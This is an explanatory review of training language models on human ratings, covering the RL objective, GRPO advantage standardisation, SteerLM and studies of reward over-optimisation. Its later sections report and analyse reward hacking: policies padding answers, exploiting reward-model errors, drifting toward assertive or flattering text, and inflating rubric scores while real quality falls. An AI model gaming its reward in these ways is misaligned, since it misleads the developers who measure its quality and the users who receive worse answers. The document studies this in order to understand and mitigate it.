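Kreutzer and colleagues found that ratings worked better, Nvidia's researchers found little difference, and Bansal and colleagues found that the answer depended on the evaluation. The first two results most plausibly differ because the comparisons recorded different information. The students in Kreutzer's translation study could only choose a translation or express no preference, while Nvidia's annotators also recorded how strong their preference was. When Nvidia's researchers ignored preference strength and used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, comparisons fell 1.5 points behind ratings. Comparisons had also done worse than ratings in the translation study.

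The reward models also differed greatly in how much they had learned beforehand. A 70-billion-parameter language model has already learned a lot about what good answers look like, so a few thousand choices may be enough to show it what annotators want. The small translation networks had to learn about quality mostly from the scores, so more detailed scores would help them more than the large model.

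How much the outputs varied in quality probably mattered too. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately chose translations that differed in quality. Bansal and colleagues drew all their answers from a single model, so many of them were about equally good and got the same score. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, 57% of pairs tied under ratings and 47% under comparisons. Comparisons have an advantage on data like these because they can separate some of the answers that get the same rating.

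Only the translation study's main test resembled neither format, since BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. Its result, which favoured ratings, is therefore the fairest test of the two formats, but its task is also the furthest from what a modern chatbot does. All three studies used the same texts for both formats but didn't give each format the same amount of annotators' time, so they don't show which one a developer with a fixed budget should choose.

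## How does a predicted rating change the policy?

Reinforcement learning uses predicted ratings to change how likely the policy is to write each response. The size of the change depends on the ratings, the KL penalty and how the training algorithm rescales the ratings.

### The objective

For a prompt $x$, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

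Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r(x,y)$ is the predicted rating of response $y$. The first term is the average predicted rating of the responses the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the same responses.

Suppose the policy stops writing half of what the starting model would have written and becomes twice as likely to write each of the remaining responses. The KL divergence is then ln 2, or 0.69. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, so the change is worthwhile if it raises the average rating by more than 0.07 points. Beta is therefore the number of points the average rating must rise to offset each unit of KL divergence from the starting model.

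### One update

The training algorithm can't calculate the average over every possible response, so it estimates the direction of improvement from a few samples. The basic formula is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big], \qquad A(y) = r(x,y) - b$$

The policy generates responses, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$ from each score to get the advantage $A$. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The algorithm can include the KL penalty by deducting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from each score before subtracting the baseline.

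Suppose the policy writes four responses with predicted ratings of 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.4. Three common ways of calculating the advantages give:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Minus the group's mean (3.0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Minus the mean of the other three | 0.80 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.80 |
| Group standardisation | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

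If the policy could write only these four responses, each with a probability of 25%, one update with the advantages in the second row and a step size of 1 would change the probabilities to 28.9%, 26.1%, 23.6% and 21.4%.

Without a baseline, all four responses would have positive advantages, so the algorithm would make all of them more likely at the expense of responses it hadn't sampled. Over many samples, the average update would have the same direction as with a baseline, because probabilities have to add up to 1 and an equal push on every response cancels out. But individual updates would be much noisier.

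The third row uses a leave-one-out baseline, which excludes the response being scored from the group's mean. Including it pulls the baseline towards that response's score and shrinks its advantage. With four responses, leaving it out makes every advantage exactly a third larger, which is the same as taking a larger step.

Group standardisation (last row) subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.447. It is usually part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard algorithm for training language models to reason.

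### What happens to the scale

Adding a constant to every rating does not change the trained policy, because it raises the average rating of every policy by the same amount and the baseline subtracts it from the advantages. This holds even if the constant differs between prompts. A scale from 1 to 5 therefore trains the same policy as a scale from 0 to 4.

Multiplying every rating by a constant $k$ does matter, because

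$$k\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = k\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Maximising the right-hand side gives the same policy as using the original ratings with a beta of $\beta/k$. Stretching a scale from 0–4 to 0–100 multiplies ratings by 25, so a developer using a beta of 0.1 would need to raise it to 2.5 to keep the same policy.

This makes published values of beta hard to compare. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and a beta of 0.003. Their reward was the "goodness" score, standardised over all the HelpSteer2 responses. In the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues used a beta of 0.005 with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The two rewards have different units, so the larger beta in the first paper doesn't necessarily mean that its policy was under tighter control.

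Wang and colleagues standardised with the same mean and standard deviation for every prompt, so a one-point difference in goodness counted equally for all prompts. Group standardisation uses a separate standard deviation for each prompt. Suppose four responses to another prompt have predicted ratings of 3.06, 3.02, 2.98 and 2.94. These differences are a tenth as large as in the first group, and most readers would probably not notice them. Yet the standardised advantages are again 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the algorithm favours the higher-rated responses just as strongly.

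The scores within a group still carry some information about distance, since the first response is still three times as far above the mean as the second. With only two responses per prompt, any two unequal scores become 1 and −1, whether they started as 4 and 0 or as 3.01 and 3.00, so they show only which response was rated higher, as a pairwise comparison would.

Cardinal ratings are meant to record that correcting a dangerous medical answer matters more than improving a joke. Subtracting each prompt's mean preserves that information, but dividing by each prompt's standard deviation removes it. If the algorithm applies the KL penalty after standardising, the division also changes the effective beta. In the group with tiny differences, it multiplies the scores by about 22, which has the same effect as dividing beta by about 22, even though the choice of response hardly matters for that prompt.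 Developers who want to preserve the distances between ratings can standardise with one standard deviation for all prompts, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Should the best of four bad answers get a positive advantage?

Subtracting the group's mean also removes information about how good the group was overall. Four responses rated 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 have advantages of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, the same as the original four. The policy therefore becomes more likely to write the response rated 1.2, which would be borderline unhelpful by the HelpSteer anchors.

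Garg and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw of GRPO. In their alternative, the baseline can't fall below a minimum acceptable score:

$$b = \max(\text{minimum acceptable score},\ \text{group mean})$$

With a minimum of 2, the four poor responses get advantages of −0.8, −1.2, −1.6 and −2, so all four become less likely. The original group's mean of 3 is already above the minimum, so its advantages don't change. Bounded ratings with anchors suit this method because a developer can look up what a 2 stands for, which isn't possible with a Bradley-Terry reward.

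The researchers tested the method on models that check answers. Each model read a problem with two candidate solutions, one correct, and rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward was 1, 0.5, −1 or −2, depending on how clearly its ratings favoured the correct solution. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the outputs failed but received a positive advantage.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | With a minimum baseline |
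|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The minimum baseline did slightly worse on the training subject and slightly better on the other, although the second difference is negligible. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, but differences of about 1.5 points without error bars are weak evidence.

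The flaw is also less serious than it sounds, because making the least bad response more likely than the others is an improvement, and the choice of a fixed baseline does not affect the average direction of the updates. The problem arises in small groups, where a single update can shift probability to a poor response that the policy happened to generate and away from better ones outside the group.

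### How much do the bounds restrain the policy?

The objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ must be the same for every response. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the rating.

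Because $Z$ is an average, it lies between $e^{\min/\beta}$ and $e^{\max/\beta}$, where min and max are the ends of the scale. It follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} \le e^{(\max-\min)/\beta}$$

A bounded scale therefore limits how much more likely any response can become, while unbounded rewards have no such general limit. The limit depends heavily on beta:

| Beta | A one-point advantage multiplies the odds by | Limit on a scale from 0 to 4 |
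|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Suppose the starting model writes an excellent answer, rated 4, 1% of the time and useless answers, rated 0, the other 99%. With a beta of 1, the best policy writes the excellent answer 36% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, it does so practically always. This is good if the rating is right. But if the reward model instead wrongly gives the 4 to some strange text that the starting model writes once in a million attempts, a beta of 0.1 makes that text nearly certain.

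The table gives the worst case, in which almost every other response scores 0. A tighter limit on how many times as likely a response rated $r$ can become is $e^{(r-\bar r)/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is the average rating of the starting model's responses. Because the scale has a maximum, a higher starting average leaves less room to make top-rated responses more likely. If that average is already 3, a response rated 4 can become at most 22,026 times as likely with a beta of 0.1, and 2.7 times as likely with a beta of 1.

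Even so, the bound barely limits the policy at the values of beta that developers choose. In Wang and colleagues' PPO training, a response one standard deviation above the starting average could in theory become $e^{333}$ times as likely, a number with 145 digits. Any particular long answer starts with a minuscule probability, so a limit this high still allows a few answers to dominate the policy's output. The researchers trained for only 64 steps, with batches of 128 and a very low learning rate, which probably restrained the policy far more than the penalty did.

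The bound also holds only if predictions stay on the scale. With a sigmoid output they always do, but a linear output can predict 4.6 for a response that annotators would have rated 4. With a beta of 0.1, those extra 0.6 points make the response another 400 times as likely.

### Asking for a rating instead of maximising it

SteerLM fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with predicted ratings, so the developer can then ask it for responses with high ratings. In the full method, the model also writes new responses and trains on the best of them, but Wang and colleagues left this step out because it had brought little benefit.

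They compared SteerLM with other ways of training Llama 2 70B:

| | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Open Assistant, no scores | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 |
| RLHF on Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |
| SteerLM, Open Assistant scores only | 6.90 | 0.539 | 825 |
| SteerLM, Open Assistant and HelpSteer scores | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |

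The full SteerLM model had the best results, and the RLHF model needed five times as much computing power. Twelve volunteers also ranked answers to the 80 opening questions of MT Bench without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model 62.9% of the time and to Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat 57.5% of the time.

However, only SteerLM had learned from the HelpSteer ratings. Without those ratings, it did about as well as DPO on MT Bench and better on TruthfulQA. Most of its lead in helpfulness therefore seems to come from the data, not the method.

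Users could also adjust SteerLM's responses. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising the requested complexity increased the reading level only from U.S. grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Nothing in this training checks whether the new responses really have the scores that the developer asked for. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, adds such a check. Its target is

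$$P(y|a,x) \propto P(a|x,y)\,P(y|x)$$

where $P(y|x)$ is an ordinary fine-tuned model and $P(a|x,y)$ is the probability, according to the reward model, that the response has the requested scores $a$. This is the formula for the best policy above, with the logarithm of that probability as the reward and a beta of 1. SteerLM 2.0 therefore has more in common with reinforcement learning than its name suggests.

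The model writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. For each response, the algorithm calculates the share of the group's probability it should have under the target, then subtracts its current share. Suppose a group has four responses that start out equally likely, and their chances of having the requested scores are 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Each has a current share of 25%, so the updates are proportional to 0.35, 0.05, −0.17 and −0.23. The updates stop once the shares match the target, so the best response does not keep gaining probability until the others have almost none.

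All the models in the next table started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B or used the same 100,000 conversations:

| | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 pairs | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, second round on newly scored responses | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
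| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench but lower than plain fine-tuning on the other three tests. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so its scores are the least independent of the four. PPO improved little except on MT Bench, and its TruthfulQA score fell noticeably. The team suspects that the policy drifted because HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. The differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are mostly within the margin of error, so the table doesn't show that any one method uses the ratings best.

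Drift can be a problem for SteerLM too, because its fine-tuning has no KL penalty. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) re-implemented the method and reports that the resulting model moved far from its starting point and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of text that a language model assigns low probability to. The Nvidia version had low perplexity, but the re-implementation was trained on different data, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

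*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) moves this kind of conditioning into pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model receives the requested features through a separate channel that the text of a conversation can't alter. This conditioning was harder for adversarial prompts to override than the prompt-based methods in the comparison. The features come from another model's internal activity, not human ratings, so the experiment doesn't test whether annotators' scores would work as well.

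### How good do the ratings have to be?

Real ratings are coarse and noisy, and some annotators are harsh. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) simulated these faults one at a time to find out which does the most damage.

The researchers first trained systems to translate TED talks from German and Chinese into English. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences once each, over 95% of which it had already seen in the first stage, and received a BLEU score from 0 to 1 for each translation. With only one translation per sentence, there was no mean score to subtract, so a second network learned to predict the expected score, which served as the baseline. When the systems received exact BLEU scores, the average BLEU of their translations, expressed out of 100, rose by 2.8 points for German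 and 1.1 for Chinese.

**Coarse ratings** came from rounding continuous scores. Six or more levels worked as well as the continuous scores, and gains shrank steadily with fewer levels. Even with only 0 and 1, the systems improved by at least a point. A scale from 0 to 4 has only five levels, but most BLEU scores were near the bottom of the range, so the upper levels were nearly empty. Human ratings that used the whole scale might need fewer levels.

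Noisy ratings did the most harm. The researchers measured how much individual Mechanical Turk workers' scores varied around the average for the same translation. Scores varied most in the middle of the scale, where a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. Adding noise with the same variance cut the improvement by about 30%, while noise with a fifth of that variance caused no loss. Averaging five independent ratings would reduce the variance to a fifth, so the result supports having several annotators rate each response.

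Skewed ratings came from raising each score to a power. A power of 4, which represents a very harsh rater, turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008. This reduced the improvement by up to 35%, while most milder distortions reduced it by less than 10%. Such harsh rating keeps the scores in order but squeezes most of them together near zero, which leaves little signal to learn from.

The simulation suggests that random errors do little harm, but it leaves out two common problems. Every rating in a run had the same skew, so the simulation didn't test what happens when strict and lenient annotators rate different responses. The noise was also independent for each rating, so it averaged out over thousands of updates. A reward model's errors don't average out, because the model repeats the same mistake on the same kind of response, and the policy can learn to produce that kind of response.

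### Coarse rewards for language models

Newer experiments have tested coarse rewards on language models, although none varied the human rating scale. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to operate computer interfaces, using a leave-one-out baseline and rewards between −1 and 1. The number of reward levels had little effect on the average test score, which was 65.1 with two levels, 65.2 with four or six, and 64.8 with eight. In *Cooper* (2025), which updates the reward model alongside the policy, converting continuous rewards to 0 or 1 lowered average accuracy somewhat, to 57.9%.

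*Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation with a reward model that outputs a single number. Discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones, despite being coarser, and the policy took longer to start exploiting the reward model's errors.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Reward models often give different scores to equally good responses. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers when the question is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year. GRPO trains the policy on these differences, and group standardisation enlarges the small ones.

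Their solution is to estimate how uncertain each score is by scoring the response several times, randomly switching off a small part of the reward model each time. Responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount go into the same group, and each group gets a whole number based on its rank. If the four responses rated between 2.94 and 3.06 ended up in one group, they would all have an advantage of 0 and the policy would not change.

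The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with four reward models and two values of beta. They compared the original scores with the grouped ones on three tests, and the results on the maths test MATH were:

| Reward model | Original, beta 0.01 | Grouped, beta 0.01 | Original, beta 0.05 | Grouped, beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
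| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Across all three tests, Viswanathan and colleagues count ten clear improvements in 24 comparisons and no significant losses. Saying there were no significant losses is generous, because grouping lowered one score from 51.6 to 33.4. That drop fell short of significance only because one of the three runs had collapsed and made the results vary enormously.

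The model scored 47.2 before training. Grouping helped most where training on the original scores had lowered that result. Where the original scores had improved the model, grouping changed the result by less than three points, except with Skywork V2, where the result dropped sharply. With the original scores, the larger beta gave a better result for every reward model, but the policy trained with ArmoRM still ended up much worse than it started.

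## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised against ratings?

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score while real quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It can happen because the reward model predicts ratings badly, or because it accurately predicts ratings that annotators gave for the wrong reasons.

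### The policy exploits errors in the predicted score

Every reward model overrates some responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely whether or not their scores are accurate, so the policy produces more of the overrated responses as well as more of the good ones.

Purely random errors in a reward model make optimisation less useful, but they don't make it harmful. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5. Quality then accounts for two-thirds of the variance in scores, so a response that scores 1.5 points above average is on average 1 point better in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this result and points out that it can't explain why quality sometimes falls.

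Their main explanation is that the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy will keep adding text even when more text no longer helps. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

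They measured the effect with a large reward model in place of annotators, because human judgments would have cost too much. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from most of these comparisons, and a policy was then optimised against each of them. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

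$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The gain is largest when $d$ is $e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.4, for example, the peak would be at a KL divergence of about 20 and all the improvement would be gone by about 148.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so policies trained against them reached a higher peak gold score. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

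Those experiments used GPT-3 models, but over-optimisation has since appeared with newer models and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fits over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable improvement depends on the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, it grows roughly as

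$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Moving further from the starting model therefore stops helping once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$. Extra data also helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores. But for the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

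All these results come from comparisons. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used models to label them, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with human ratings. The theoretical limit should also apply to ratings, because its proof depends on how many responses have been judged, not on whether the judgments are comparisons or ratings. The fitted constants may change, since ratings contain different information and different errors from comparisons.

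The usual remedy is to collect new judgments on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but improves performance less each time.

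### The same thing happens with a bounded score

The closest evidence for ratings comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, between 0 and 1. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on such rewards with GRPO. Every 20 steps, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to separate test questions.

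On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce this pattern, but one that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount can't.

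Yang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the fixed criteria. If every rubric rewards good organisation, for example, a policy can earn credit on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. To reduce the problem, they leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. With half left out, the stronger judge's average score still declined, but by less, and late in training it was 2 points higher on medicine and 7 points higher on science than with all the criteria.

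Developers could try the same method on attribute ratings by leaving out a random attribute at each step. It would probably work badly with HelpSteer2, where correctness and helpfulness are almost the same score, because when one was left out, the other would still reward the same things. Yang and colleagues handled overlapping criteria by dropping them together.

### Annotators' biases become rewards

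Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's judgments as correct by definition, so their experiments couldn't detect mistakes in the labels. If annotators give an extra point to confident answers, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will do the same.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this bias by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5 for quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

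Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They even reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers could be wrong too, but they had more reason than a hurried crowdworker to check the facts.

Assertiveness correlated with the quality rating at 0.68. This doesn't show how much raters rewarded an assertive tone, because better answers may also sound more confident. In a separate experiment, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

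Scoring correctness separately would not remove the bias, because the bias affected the error judgments themselves. The study also found a halo effect, in which annotators marked answers written for a different prompt as containing more factual errors and contradictions, even though those faults don't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators, but expect these to help only partly. For factual questions, annotators also need the time and sources to check claims.

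The evidence that training amplifies assertiveness is much weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models in the study at the same level of rated quality. But it differed from them in other ways, and its human feedback consisted of comparisons rather than ratings.

Length is a similar problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the weight in a set of rubrics was for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding something. After training, responses met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. They also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The study is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the errors. HelpSteer's correctness anchors are less one-sided because they penalise misleading statements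 as well as omissions.

Correcting for length doesn't reliably solve the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction in DPO did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ODIN, a method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and trains the policy only on the quality output. The policy's answers still became four times as long as the starting model's and lost every comparison with them. A policy that can no longer gain from length can still exploit other errors, some of which may involve writing more.

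A policy could learn to flatter in the same way if annotators gave higher ratings to answers that praised them or agreed with their opinions. The risk should be greatest when people rate replies to their own messages, as in PRISM, because a reply to a stranger's prompt gives them less reason to feel flattered. None of these experiments measured this effect.

### The signal weakens near the ceiling

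As a policy improves, more of its responses get predicted ratings close to 4. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 3.95, 3.93, 3.91 and 3.89. Group standardisation gives them the same advantages as scores of 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.4.

The policy update pushes equally hard in both groups, even though the predicted ranking is much more reliable in one than in the other. If each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and nothing else is known about the responses, the response with a predicted rating of 3.6 has a 99.8% probability of being better than the one with 2.4. For the responses with 3.95 and 3.89, the probability is only 56%.

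These pushes don't simply cancel out, because a reward model's errors are consistent. If the model adds 0.05 for a confident opening, that small preference may decide the order of nearly every group of good responses, and standardisation makes it count as much as a large difference would each time.

Yang and colleagues' medical experiment fits this account. Between steps 400 and 600, when the stronger judge's score was below its peak, the policy's average reward on its training prompts was 98% of the maximum. This left little room for real differences, but GRPO still standardised those that remained. Yang and colleagues did not test whether standardisation caused the decline.

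Mistakes about the best responses also matter more than mistakes about bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, proved this for a simplified case in which each response's true quality is its percentile among the starting model's responses, from 0 to 1. The best policy rarely writes anything with a low score, so errors there hardly affect it. With a beta of 0.02, the average response from that policy would have these percentiles:

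| Reward model's treatment of responses | Average percentile |
|---|---|
| All in the right order | 98 |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 98 |
| Best tenth all given the same score | 95 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 92 |

A ceiling effect that makes good responses tie therefore lowers quality somewhat, but in this example only half as much as ranking them backwards does. A developer who can't reliably distinguish scores of 3.95 and 3.89 should treat them as equal. Grouping scores by their uncertainty does this. Using the same standard deviation for all prompts has nearly the same effect, because it makes the advantages in the near-ceiling group one-twentieth the size of those in the other group.

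The alternative is to make scores more accurate for the best responses. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare excellent responses from stronger models and add rubric criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% after four rounds with varied, excellent responses, compared with 22.4% after one round with merely good responses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, which favours the method. The same reasoning still applies to human ratings. Developers who want a policy to keep improving need annotators to rate excellent responses on a scale whose anchors can distinguish between them.

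### Why unlimited errors are dangerous

A KL penalty should discourage a policy from writing responses that its starting model almost never wrote. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

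Suppose the starting model writes a text overrated by 1,000 points once in a million responses. A policy that writes it once in a thousand gains about one point of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the starting model also writes a text overrated by a million points once in a trillion responses, a policy that writes that text once in a million gains about the same reward, with a divergence of just 0.00001. The larger error gives the same gain with less divergence. If this pattern continues without limit, the average reward can be as high as you like while the policy stays almost identical to the starting model and is no more useful.

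Light-tailed errors don't have this property. If an error of $t$ points has a probability of $e^{-t}$, raising the average rating by one point this way takes a KL divergence of about 1, however large $t$ is. If quality has no upper limit and light-tailed errors are independent of it, weakening the KL penalty keeps raising the quality of the optimal policy.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, both trained on comparisons. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for strange sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13, so it was a very poor way for a policy to gain reward.

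Catastrophic failure of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain ordinary over-optimisation. A better explanation is that errors are not independent of quality. For example, a policy that pads its answers can gain reward while losing quality, even if no single error is very large.

Bounded rewards rule out the heavy-tailed case, which limits how much a policy can gain from rating errors but doesn't prevent it from exploiting them. On a scale from 0 to 4, no error can exceed four points, so an overrated text must make up at least a quarter of a policy's responses to raise the average by one point. If the starting model wrote that text once in a million responses, reaching a quarter requires a KL divergence of about 2.9. With a beta of 1, the penalty would be 2.9 points, more than the gain, but with a beta of 0.1 it would be only 0.29, and exploiting the error would still increase the policy's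 net reward.

### Clipping and reshaping the reward

Clipping is the simplest way to keep the predictions of a linear output within the rating scale. If the scale ends at 4, any prediction above 4 becomes 4, so the policy gains nothing by raising the raw prediction from 4 to 4.6. A smooth curve has a similar effect but flattens gradually, so the reward still rises slightly near the top of the scale.

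Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one such curve for Bradley-Terry rewards. They call a response "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula. $u$ rises about one point for each point of $r$ when $r$ is far below the reference, and hardly rises when $r$ is far above it. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With a beta of 1, training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10. Training on $u$ multiplies them by 1.01, which seems more sensible because a reward model probably can't distinguish the two.

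The transformation also changes how attributes combine. If one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two attributes, and another has chances of 45% and 99%, their summed raw rewards are equal. After the transformation, the sum represents the probability that a response is good on both attributes, if the two judgments are independent, so it favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed rewards gave better results at every strength of KL penalty.

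Applying this formula directly to a 0-to-4 rating would make little sense, because differences between ratings aren't log-odds. Developers could instead train a model to predict the probability that an annotator will give at least a 3, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The formula's derivation also covers good-or-bad labels like this one.

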